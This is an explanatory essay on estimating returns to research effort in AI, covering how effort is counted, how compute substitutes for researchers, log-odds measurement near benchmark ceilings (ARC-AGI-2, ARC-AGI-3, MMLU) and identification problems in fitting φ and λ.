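The rule has two weaknesses. It doesn't distinguish between powers of A, because if A grows exponentially, so does A^k. The sign of φ therefore remains a matter of choice unless there is another reason to prefer one scale. The rule also nearly assumes that φ is below one, because only then does exponential effort lead to exponential performance. Someone who takes the exponential of an index because of this rule, and then finds a φ below one, has mostly recovered their own assumption.

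Algorithmic efficiency is less prone to both problems because its units have a meaning independent of the rule, since doubling efficiency halves the computing power required. It is therefore the best default for estimating φ in machine learning, even though it is hard to measure. The time horizon also has natural units, but tasks that take people twice as long are not necessarily twice as hard. A measured link between Elo and computing power, like the one for Stockfish, is a better reason to take exponentials of Elo ratings than the shape of the curve is.

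### Counting research effort

In the steady state, φ equals 1 − λg_R/g_A, so underestimating how fast effort has grown leads to overestimating φ. A count that misses half the researchers every year still gives the right growth rate, so it changes the estimate of θ but not of φ.

The simplest measure of research effort is the number of people publishing in a field. Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, to count distinct authors in four areas of software. For computer vision they included only papers tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning", while for reinforcement learning they used a single tag. They warn that the results depend on these definitions, and they had too little data to test others. Author counts also miss the staff of companies that don't publish their research.

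Every measure of research effort raises the problem of how broadly to count. For a chess program, one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. Narrow counts of a young field tend to grow faster because they start from a lower base, and so they give a lower φ. For semiconductors, however, the broader of Bloom and colleagues' counts grew faster.

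A broad count can also hide a shift within the total. Douglas and Verstyuk measured computing power for the entire American computing sector and assumed that AI's share of it was constant. They acknowledge that the share has probably grown. The revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for AI, rose from the equivalent of 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. If AI's share rose, their series understates the growth of research effort in AI.

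Contributions from other fields, such as the neural-network methods that Stockfish borrowed, are even harder to count. Bloom and colleagues had to abandon a study of the falling price of light because the improvements came from work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't assemble a series that covered all of it. If outside help grows faster than measured research effort, the estimate of φ will be too high, because progress that came from outside the field will be attributed to earlier work within it.

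Dividing spending by wages is meant to adjust for differences in researcher quality, but Erdil and colleagues note that this may not be enough if the latest recruit is less productive than the average researcher on the same pay. Effort would then have grown more slowly than the adjusted count, and φ would be higher than estimated. Rapid increases in spending can also push up wages and other prices, so doubling the budget buys less than twice as much research. Douglas and Verstyuk use a plain headcount instead. They justify this by noting that pay in the relevant occupations has stayed at a constant premium over average pay since 1970, which suggests that the typical worker's relative skill hasn't changed much.

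For companies at the frontier of AI, the number of staff measures research effort more directly than the number of paper authors. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a commercial database of companies, which doesn't separate researchers and engineers from product and operations staff. This doesn't matter if the proportions stay constant, but if a laboratory hires salespeople faster than researchers, total headcount exaggerates the growth in research effort.

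Researchers also need computing power for experiments. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's testing platform. This measures experimental activity and does not count developers. In large AI companies, experiments use most of the computing power allocated to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models it released, with similar proportions at Chinese companies. The size of a company's best-known model may therefore be a poor guide to how much computing power its researchers have.

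A measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than a model in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). According to Erdil and colleagues, many measures don't. American research spending, divided by wages, fails to predict productivity growth at the usual level of statistical significance, whereas the number of tests run on the chess engine Stockfish does meet the standard. Meeting it doesn't prove that effort causes progress, because people may do more research when a field looks promising.

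### Combining researchers and computing power

An estimate of φ needs a single figure for the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

L is the number of researchers, E is the computing power for experiments and K is the computing power for running AI systems that help with research. Each S is a share of spending and each g is a growth rate.

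The formula assumes that laboratories minimise their costs by shifting money between inputs until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research effort whichever input it goes to. Each input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of effort to that input. If researchers account for a third of spending, for example, 3 per cent more researchers add 1 per cent to effort. The formula also assumes that doubling every input doubles R, but this is only a convention, because λ accounts for any diminishing returns. If laboratories misjudge what they need, the shares reflect their beliefs about what each input is worth. If they can't buy as many chips as they want at the going price, the shares will give computing power too little weight.

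To illustrate how much the weights matter, suppose that efficiency grows by 60 per cent a year, research staff by 20 per cent and computing power for experiments by 80 per cent, and that λ is one.

| Measure of effort | Growth of effort | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 20% | 0.67 |
| Staff weighted 80%, computing power 20% | 32% | 0.47 |
| Staff weighted one third, computing power two thirds | 60% | 0 |

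Leaving out computing power turns a φ of zero into a φ of 0.67. The middle row uses the weights of Douglas and Verstyuk, who based them on the share of payroll in the American research and development industry. With a weight of 0.2, computing power that doubles every two years would by itself double research output only every ten years, which is how they explain the slow growth of papers and patents. For AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing models, which is closer to the last row.

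Researchers can get the same figure for effort growth by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total spending, but the right price index is hard to find. Suppose spending grows by 50 per cent a year, wages rise by 6 per cent and computing power gets 30 per cent cheaper. If a third of the money goes to staff and the rest to computing power, input prices fall by 18 per cent on average, so effort grows by 68 per cent. Dividing spending by wages alone, as Bloom and colleagues do in other industries, would give effort growth of only 44 per cent and so a higher φ. Cunningham and colleagues say that no existing price index suits AI research, because wages and the price of computing power move so differently.

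Data are also scarce, because no laboratory publishes what it spends on running AI systems for research. That spending was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Omitting this spending is therefore much easier to justify for estimates whose data end in 2024 than for newer ones.

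### Can computing power replace researchers?

Spending shares describe the effect of small changes in each input. They don't show what happens if one input grows much faster than the others for a long time. That depends on how easily laboratories can replace one input with another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, laboratories increase the ratio of computing power to researchers by σ per cent. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one, in which case a shortage of either holds back research. At zero, laboratories need them in fixed proportions.

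Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems that could do all the work of human researchers would set off explosive progress even if computing power stayed fixed. They calculate that if σ is above one, explosive progress requires φ + λ to exceed one, which they consider possible. If σ is below one, computing power limits how far research effort can rise, so explosive progress requires φ itself to exceed one, which they consider fairly implausible.

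They estimated σ at 2.58, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers.

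A second version of the model assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest model. This may be the better measure, because a realistic experiment needs more computing power as the best models grow. The price of one of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet spending shifted towards experiments, as expected if researchers and experiments are complements. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

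This choice affects estimates of φ as well as σ. The made-up laboratory described earlier spends a third of its money on staff. If its training runs grow as fast as its computing power for experiments, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays constant. Effort then grows by about 7 per cent a year instead of 60, and the implied φ is 0.89 instead of zero.

The evidence doesn't show which version is right. If raw computing power were the correct input, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed drastically. That counts against the first version but doesn't establish the second, which has a serious data problem. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming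 a constant number of frontier experiments. It also means that when the regression holds training compute fixed, research compute is fixed too, and only staff numbers can vary. The estimate near zero therefore reflects how hiring responded to prices and provides no independent information about experiments.

The estimate that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute also fits poorly with a ratio of one to three. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same factor in every company and year, but nobody has shown that it was. Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate many of the wages from job postings and salary websites, guess which chips each company used, and treat all researchers as equally skilled. The versions of their model disagreed in the same way across the several variations they tried, so the disagreement comes more from the choice of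 model than from any single data point.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest how AI companies could gather better evidence. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing power and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, the company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.

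## Absolute and relative gains near a benchmark's ceiling

For many machine learning tasks, the only long record of progress is a list of scores on one benchmark. A laboratory that starts at 98 per cent can gain at most two points, however good its research is. The table compares a one-point gain with two larger ones.

| Gain | Points | Ratio of scores | Share of errors removed | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
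| 50 to 60 per cent | 10 | 1.20 | 20% | 1.50 |
| 90 to 95 per cent | 5 | 1.06 | 50% | 2.11 |
| 98 to 99 per cent | 1 | 1.01 | 50% | 2.02 |

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. A system that scores 90 per cent has odds of 9, and one that scores 95 per cent has odds of 19, which is 2.11 times as high. Going from 50 to 60 per cent is the largest gain in the table when measured by points or by the ratio of scores, but the smallest when measured by the share of errors removed or by the ratio of odds.

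Whether the absolute or the relative gain matters more depends on the use. If a system answers 1,000 separate questions a day, raising its accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent prevents 100 mistakes a day, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent prevents only 10. But if a job requires 50 steps in a row to go right, a system that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes the job in 36 per cent of attempts, and one at 99 per cent finishes it in about 60 per cent. A system at 60 per cent per step would practically never finish.

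The share of errors removed is a poor measure of progress at low scores. Going from 1 to 2 per cent doubles the number of right answers but removes only about 1 per cent of the errors. The odds of a right answer rise by a factor of 2.02, the same as from 98 to 99 per cent.

### From scores to odds

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used the odds to measure progress on two computer-vision benchmarks, one for classifying images and one for detecting objects. They assumed that the score P, written as a fraction, depends on the performance level A in this way:

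P = A/(1 + A)

Solving for A gives A = P/(1 − P), which is the odds. A is 1 at a score of 50 per cent, 9 at 90 per cent, 99 at 99 per cent and 999 at 99.9 per cent, so it has no ceiling. The logarithm of A is the log-odds. Between two dates it changes by:

log(A₂/A₁) = log(P₂/P₁) + log((1 − P₁)/(1 − P₂))

The first term on the right is the log gain in accuracy, and the second is the log reduction in error. When accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the terms are 0.05 and 0.69, for a total of 0.75. When it rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the total is the same but the two values are reversed. The odds are therefore approximately equal to the accuracy near the bottom of the scale and to the inverse of the error rate near the top. Besiroglu and colleagues treat the total as proportional progress, g, so a total of 0.69 means that A has doubled.

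They chose this curve partly because they think the hardest parts of innovation are making initial headway on a problem and perfecting the solution. On their curve, A has to rise 11-fold to raise a score from 1 to 10 per cent or from 90 to 99 per cent, but only 2.25-fold to raise it from 40 to 60 per cent. They add that economists use similar curves for other outcomes with a fixed maximum, such as the chance of winning a contest or persuading an audience. The curve also lets them calculate progress directly from published scores.

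Besiroglu and colleagues also argue that the curve agrees with scaling laws, in which error falls as a power of the amount of compute. At high scores the error, 1 − P, is roughly 1/A. If φ is below one and a field multiplies its research effort by m at every date, A eventually rises by a factor of m^r, where r = λ/(1 − φ). The error therefore falls by the same factor, which is a power law. In their appendix, they give the exponent as λ alone because they drop the factor 1/(1 − φ) when they take a logarithm. Correcting this changes the exponent, but the relationship is still a power law.

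The agreement is looser than it looks, though. Scaling laws describe what happens when researchers train larger versions of a model with the same methods, whereas this derivation concerns the computing power a field uses over many years to find better methods, so a power law in one doesn't guarantee a power law in the other.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve with a different steepness for each benchmark, so the odds on each benchmark are a different power of the underlying capability measure. The same improvement in capability may double the odds on one benchmark and raise them by half on another. As with any power rescaling, log-odds can show whether φ is above or below one if the curve is right, but the exact value of φ depends on the benchmark.

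### How a ceiling creates a false fishing-out effect

Suppose φ is one and effort is constant, so the odds grow at a constant rate g. Differentiating P = A/(1 + A) with respect to time gives the rate at which the score rises:

dP/dt = (dA/dt)/(1 + A)² = gA/(1 + A)² = g P(1 − P)

The rise is fastest at 50 per cent and shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 100. If the score starts at 50 per cent and the odds double every year, the yearly scores are 50, 66.7, 80, 88.9, 94.1 and 97.0 per cent. The gains fall from 16.7 points in the first year to 2.9 in the fifth, although nothing about the research has changed.

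A researcher who used the raw score as the performance level would estimate the elasticity of dP/dt to P. Taking the logarithm of g P(1 − P) and differentiating with respect to log P gives:

elasticity = 1 − P/(1 − P) = (1 − 2P)/(1 − P)

This elasticity is zero at 50 per cent and −8 at 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, raising the score by 1 per cent (0.9 points) therefore lowers the points gained per year by about 8 per cent. An elasticity of −8 is more severe than any of the crop results in Bloom and colleagues, but the true φ in this example is one, so the apparent fishing-out effect comes entirely from the scale.

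For other values of φ, the same steps give a rate of score gains proportional to P^φ (1 − P)^(2−φ). The elasticity of this rate with respect to the score is (φ − 2P)/(1 − P).

| Score | True φ = 0.5 | True φ = 1 | True φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 90% | −13 | −8 | −3 |
| 95% | −28 | −18 | −8 |

At a score of 10 per cent, the apparent elasticity is close to the true one because the score and the odds are nearly equal when scores are low. At 90 per cent, the apparent elasticity is negative in every column, including φ = 1.5, which Cunningham and colleagues would call self-sustaining acceleration. Falling point gains near the top of a benchmark are therefore compatible with slowing, steady or explosive progress in the underlying technology.

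### The record on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests whether AI systems can solve unfamiliar problems. The record score rose from 84.6 per cent on 12 February 2026 to 92.5 per cent on 9 July and 95.0 per cent on 3 September.

| Interval in 2026 | Record | Length in months | Points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February to 9 July | 84.6 to 92.5 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.17 |
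| 9 July to 3 September | 92.5 to 95.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.23 |

Progress slowed by 17 per cent when measured in points but sped up by 40 per cent in log-odds. We would expect this if the technology was improving faster but the benchmark's ceiling limited the gains in points.

However, the apparent acceleration depends on very few puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, its competition uses 120 evaluation tasks. If the record scores come from a set of the same size, 92.5 per cent is 111 tasks and 95.0 per cent is 114. If one fewer task had been solved in September, the score would have been 94.2 per cent and log-odds would have risen by only 0.15 a month, more slowly than in the earlier interval.

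The last score also comes from a different source, OpenAI's own table of results for its model GPT-6 Astra. For the models on its verified list, ARC Prize counts tasks that a model didn't complete as incorrect, and it labels results "preview" if they are unofficial and may come from incomplete testing. A developer that reran unfinished tasks would get a higher score from the same model. Spending per task can also differ, and a record score doesn't show whether a model got better or just had more time to think.

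Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, 2.1 points below the record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize described this score as matching previous top scores. If a 2.1-point gap counts as a tie, the 2.5-point gain between July and September means little.

The starting date also matters. ARC Prize (2025) reported in December that the best commercial model it had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent. Between then and 12 February, the top score rose by 47 points and the odds rose ninefold. Even counting from 1 December, that is about 20 points and 0.9 units of log-odds a month, several times the pace of either later interval. By both measures, progress was much slower after February. The measures give different results only for the comparison between spring and summer, where the data are weakest.

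#### Noise and set-up effects

Near the ceiling, log-odds exaggerate small differences as well as revealing real ones. If a score comes from n independent questions, the standard error of its log-odds is roughly 1/√(nP(1 − P)). With 120 questions, this is 0.18 at a score of 50 per cent, 0.42 at 95 per cent and 0.92 at 99 per cent. In percentage points, the standard error falls from 4.6 at a score of 50 per cent to 0.9 at 99 per cent. The gain in log-odds on ARC-AGI-2 from July to September was 0.43, about one standard error of the September score. Two models tend to fail the same hard questions, so comparing them on the same test is somewhat more precise than these standard errors suggest.

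ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, is one example. It consists of interactive games whose rules and goals the system has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

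| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Odds | Provider Adapter harness | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 0.63 | 98.4% | 62 |
| high | 54.8% | 1.21 | 99.9% | 999 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 1.46 | 98.4% | 62 |
| max | 62.7% | 1.68 | 98.6% | 70 |

With the standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points and multiplied the odds by 2.7. With the other harness, the "high" setting scored 99.9 and the "max" setting scored 98.6, a difference of 1.3 points but a 14-fold difference in odds. Extra reasoning is unlikely to have reduced the odds that much, so most of the difference is probably chance. In a log-odds series, though, a rise from 98.6 to 99.9 would look like a large breakthrough.

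Changing the harness had an even larger effect, raising the odds 42-fold at maximum effort with the same model. A series of scores that changes set-up can therefore show more progress in a day than years of research would produce. Converting the scores to log-odds can't correct this, and it makes the jump look larger when the new score is close to 100.

ARC-AGI-3 also illustrates the lower half of the curve. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6, released three months later. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the standard harness. Progress seems to speed up when measured in percentage points, with gains of 7, 22 and 33, but the odds rose by shrinking factors of about 20, five and four. Alberto called GPT-5.6's score scandalously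 bad compared with people and scandalously good compared with other models, and both descriptions are fair. The steps took very different amounts of time, so neither sequence is enough to estimate φ.

A gain on a benchmark can also be real but narrow. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, and it scored lower than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. If laboratories train for a particular test, gains in log-odds on that test will overstate gains in general performance.

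### When the real limits aren't 0 and 100

The formula for the odds assumes that a useless system scores zero and a perfect one scores 100. On a multiple-choice test with four options, however, random guessing gets 25 per cent on average. If some questions have wrong answers in the key, even a perfect system will lose points. Calling the guessing floor f and the true ceiling c, one can adjust the curve so that the score runs from f to c:

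A = (P − f)/(c − P)

When f is zero and c is one, A is the ordinary odds. The floor matters most at low scores. Going from 30 to 40 per cent multiplies the ordinary odds by 1.56, but with a floor of 25 per cent it multiplies A by 3.5, because the system started out barely better than guessing. A series that ignores the floor therefore understates early progress and makes later progress look better by comparison. Scores at or below the floor make A zero or negative, so it has no logarithm and those scores have to be left out of the series.

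Faulty questions distort the measurement of gains most when scores are near the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, going from 92 to 95 per cent multiplies the ratio of the score to the remaining gap by 1.65. If 4 per cent of the questions are faulty and the true ceiling is 96 per cent, the same gain multiplies that ratio by 4.1, because it closes three quarters of the gap. The difference between these two results is larger than most effects one would want to measure.

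Ignoring the faulty questions also brings back the false fishing-out effect that log-odds are supposed to remove. Suppose the ceiling is 96 per cent and A doubles every year, from 16 to 32 to 64. The scores are then 90.4, 93.1 and 94.5 per cent. Someone who assumes a ceiling of 100 per cent would find that the odds rose by 44 per cent in the first year and only 28 per cent in the second. Those odds can never exceed 24 (96/4), however good the technology gets.

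The best remedy is to check the questions and remove the bad ones. Checking only the questions that the best models get wrong takes less work, but it misses bad questions where the model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key. Those questions can also push a score above the supposed ceiling, particularly if the key was in the model's training data. The formula then gives a negative A.

Very hard questions cause a similar but temporary problem. Suppose 95 per cent of a benchmark consists of ordinary questions and the rest are 1,000 times as hard, meaning a system needs an A of 1,000 to get half of them right. When A doubles from 50 to 100, the score goes from 93.4 to 94.5 per cent and the odds rise by only 22 per cent. When A doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the score goes from 97.4 to 98.3 per cent and the odds rise by 53 per cent. The field seems to stall and then recover, though the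 technology improved at the same proportional rate throughout. During the stall, nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the remaining questions are hard or faulty.

### Falling gains on MMLU

We can try these corrections on El Louadi's (2025) argument, in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, against the idea that AI could start improving itself at an accelerating rate. Part of his evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Yearly gains on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual R&D spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi concludes that research effort has diminishing returns.

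The fall in points can't establish this by itself, for the reasons above. Converting the gains into log-odds also requires the scores at which they occurred. A gain of 16.1 points multiplies the odds by at least 1.91, with the minimum when it is centred on 50 per cent. A gain of 3.6 points can match this only if it ends at about 95.7 per cent or higher. Unless the 2025 gain took the record to that level, progress therefore slowed in log-odds too, at least if the ceiling is 100 per cent.

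To see how much it might have slowed, suppose scores rose from 44 to 60.1 per cent in 2021 and from 88 to 91.6 per cent in 2025. The table applies different floors and ceilings to these hypothetical scores. Its last column gives the φ that would reconcile the two gains with El Louadi's spending figures, assuming that spending in 2021 was $52 billion and that λ is one.

| Scale | Growth factor, 2021 | Growth factor, 2025 | Later gain as a share of the earlier one | Implied φ |
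|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | – | – | 22% | −5.6 |
| Log-odds, from 0 to 100 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 61% | 0.0 |
| Log-odds, from 25 to 100 | 2.59 | 1.51 | 43% | 0.0 |
| Log-odds, from 0 to 96 | 1.98 | 1.89 | 93% | 0.4 |
| Log-odds, from 25 to 96 | 2.68 | 1.92 | 66% | 0.3 |

On these assumptions, most of the apparent slowdown in yearly progress comes from the ceiling. Yearly progress fell by 78 per cent in points but by only 7 to 57 per cent in log-odds. Allowing for a guessing floor makes the log-odds slowdown larger by raising the early gain, and assuming a lower ceiling makes it smaller by raising the late gain. With raw scores, φ is −5.6, which would indicate a strong fishing-out effect, but with every version of log-odds it is between zero and about 0.4.

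El Louadi's conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. Spending rose almost fivefold, so even the most favourable row implies a large fall in proportional progress per dollar, and φ is below one in every row. With λ at 0.5, the log-odds rows give φ values from about 0.3 to 0.7. But two yearly gains are far too few for a serious estimate. The spending figures are also a doubtful measure of research effort, because they come from sources such as PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in companies, and may include much that is unrelated to improving language models. If research effort grew more slowly than that spending, φ would be higher. Laboratories also have less reason to work on a test once most of its remaining questions are faulty or unimportant.

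### A different curve can reverse the result

The S-shaped curve is an assumption, even with the right floor and ceiling. Another simple curve that rises from zero to 100 per cent is P = 1 − e^(−A), for which A = −log(1 − P). On this curve, each extra unit of A removes about 63 per cent of the remaining errors.

| Gain | Growth factor of A if P = A/(1 + A) | Growth factor of A if P = 1 − e^(−A) |
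|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 per cent | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| 90 to 95 per cent | 2.11 | 1.30 |
| 98 to 99 per cent | 2.02 | 1.18 |

On the second curve, the gain from 50 to 60 per cent is the largest of the three, as it was in percentage points. Near the ceiling, halving the error rate doubles performance on the first curve, whereas on the second it adds 0.69 units at any level of performance. If the errors halve every year with constant effort, φ is close to one on the first curve and exactly zero on the second.

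Replacing a performance measure with its logarithm raises the same problem, because at high scores the second A is roughly the logarithm of the first. Scores on one benchmark can't show which curve is right, since either can fit any series if A can take any path, so choosing between them requires outside evidence. Scaling laws support the first curve, because on the second the error would fall exponentially with A rather than as a power of it. A direct measurement of how much computing power each extra point saves, like the one for Stockfish, would be better evidence.

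### Successive records, up to 2021

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, found that gains on benchmarks shrink even after the conversion to log-odds. They collected record scores up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that tracked machine learning results. For their main estimate, they used 967 improvements on 254 benchmarks, holding back the latest record on each to try to predict it.

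Because no benchmark had more than 13 improvements, they estimated a common trend for all of them. It related the size of the improvement in log-odds to its position in the sequence, t:

log(size) = α + β log t

Here α varies between benchmarks and β is the same for all. Erdil and Sevilla estimated β at −0.57, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.69 to −0.46. The second improvement is therefore typically 67 per cent as large as the first, the fourth 45 per cent and the tenth 27 per cent. A typical first improvement raised the odds by about 24 per cent, and a typical tenth by about 6 per cent. When they used the trend to predict the records they had held back, the average error was 10.6 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent for a forecast of no improvement.

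They had first noticed the pattern in speedrunning, where players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Speedrunning has much longer series of records, and their data covered 1,731 records in 25 categories, with β at about −0.93. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that their total is finite and the record approaches a fixed limit. If β is −1 or higher, the total keeps growing without limit, and on a benchmark the error rate tends to zero.

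Since −0.57 is well above the threshold, Erdil and Sevilla concluded that machine-learning benchmarks were still far from their lowest possible error rates. They suspected that most benchmarks have some irreducible error and expected the trend to change as scores approached it. The conclusion is only suggestive, because a short series may not slow noticeably until it is very close to a limit. Their data also couldn't establish that the improvements follow a power of t, because an exponential decline predicted the held-back records almost as well, with an average error of 10.8 per cent.

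Shrinking improvements could in principle be a matter of luck. If each attempt were a random draw from a fixed set of possibilities, new records would become increasingly rare. Erdil and Sevilla show that, at a constant rate of attempts, each record would take about 2.7 times as long as the one before. In their data, the gaps between records were roughly constant or lengthened slowly, so this explanation fails unless the number of attempts grew exponentially. The steady gaps also mean that more frequent publication alone does not explain the smaller improvements. Yearly progress in log-odds also slowed.

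If research effort on these benchmarks was constant or growing, that slowdown implies that φ is below one. With constant effort, the idea production function implies that yearly gains in log-odds eventually shrink in proportion to 1/t, which corresponds to a β of −1 if records come at regular intervals. The observed decline was slower, perhaps because effort grew or because the series is short and the predicted decline starts out slower than 1/t. Erdil and Sevilla tried to fit a similar equation to the speedrunning records and got poor results.

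The first few records on a new benchmark may also be unusually easy to set, because early gains come from applying methods that researchers have spent years developing on other tasks. For speedrunning, Erdil and Sevilla suggest a "resource overhang", in which players start with far more effort available than the first records require. If new benchmarks start with a similar surplus, improvements on each one would shrink as researchers used it up, even if the field as a whole kept progressing at the same pace.

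## Estimating the elasticity from data

Even with a good count of research effort and a performance series that has no ceiling, researchers still have to infer φ and λ. Erdil and colleagues compare four methods, which differ in how much data they need and in how they treat progress that research effort doesn't explain.

### Dividing the growth rates

The simplest method divides the average growth rate of performance by the average growth rate of research effort:

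r = g_A / g_R

This requires only the first and last values of each series. If performance grew by 8 per cent a year and effort by 10 per cent, r is 0.8.

The formula is exact in the steady state. Elsewhere, rearranging the earlier equation for the growth rate of g gives the size of the error:

g_A / g_R = r − (growth rate of g) / ((1 − φ) g_R)

If φ is below one, the ratio is too high when proportional progress is slowing down, because the growth rate of g is then negative, and too low when progress is speeding up. The error tends to be small when λ is large, because progress then adjusts quickly to changes in effort. When λ is small, a field can take decades to approach its steady state. Cunningham and colleagues use the ratio for AI because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth, but they don't expect it to stay accurate if AI systems themselves start to speed up research.

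The ratio also can't test whether φ is below one, because the method assumes that it is. Steady growth under rising effort requires a φ below one, since with a φ of one or more, rising effort would make proportional progress faster every year. But the formula φ = 1 − λ/r gives a value below one whenever both growth rates are positive, even if they aren't steady.

For example, suppose that φ and λ are both one, effort grows by 10 per cent a year, and performance starts out growing by 5 per cent a year. Ten years later performance is growing by nearly 14 per cent a year, and its average growth over the decade is 8.6 per cent. The ratio of this average to the growth rate of effort is 0.86, which would imply a φ of about −0.16. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly report a fishing-out effect.

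If g stayed constant while effort rose, that would be evidence for a φ below one, provided that effort affects progress at all. But checking this requires measurements of g over time, which are often unavailable. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, had only an average growth rate for the efficiency of language models, so they assumed that progress had been constant. They call the evidence for this assumption quite weak, and suggest that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

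#### A version for fields outside the steady state

If λ is known, three readings of performance are enough to find φ without assuming a steady state. Erdil and colleagues take the solution of the idea production function at two later dates and divide one by the other, which removes θ:

((A₂/A₀)^(1−φ) − 1) / ((A₁/A₀)^(1−φ) − 1) = (sum of R^λ up to time 2) / (sum of R^λ up to time 1)

Suppose performance is 1, 4 and 9 at three equally spaced dates. If effort was constant, the right-hand side is 2 and the solution is φ = 0.5, which makes the left-hand side (3 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 2. If effort doubled at the middle date, φ is 0.16 when λ is 0.5 and −0.18 when λ is 1.

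Bloom and colleagues use a related shortcut. They divide the fall in the logarithm of research productivity by the rise in the logarithm of performance, which gives 1 − φ when λ is one. The shortcut can give a φ above one, as it did for one measure of cotton research. Erdil and colleagues advise against it because it can be inaccurate when growth is fast or the sampling periods are long, although they estimate the error for the American economy at only a few per cent.

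### Why steady growth reveals only r

A correct value of r still leaves φ unknown. Since r = λ/(1 − φ), every λ has a φ that fits. If r is 0.8, the possibilities include:

| λ | φ | Net effect of past progress on absolute progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.69 | standing on shoulders |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | standing on shoulders |
| 0.8 | 0 | none |
| 1 | −0.25 | fishing out |

More years of the same growth wouldn't narrow this down. The logarithm of proportional progress is:

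log g = log θ + λ log R − (1 − φ) log A

If effort grows by 10 per cent a year and performance by 8 per cent, log R rises by 0.10 a year and log A by 0.08. If λ is one and φ is −0.25, effort adds 0.10 to log g each year and the higher performance level subtracts 0.10. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.375, each effect is 0.05. In both cases g stays constant, so the two pairs of values fit the data equally well, which economists call an identification problem.

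Real series are never perfectly steady, so they contain some information about φ and λ, but often very little. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if the logarithms of performance and effort have a correlation of ρ (rho), n observations are about as useful for separating the two exponents as n(1 − ρ²) uncorrelated observations. For the American economy the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three uncorrelated observations. Matching 67 uncorrelated observations would take roughly 1,300 years of equally correlated data.

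For the American economy, they estimate φ at −4.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so λ could plausibly be anything from zero to almost three. Their estimate of r is much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only after they excluded the cases in which λ came out negative.

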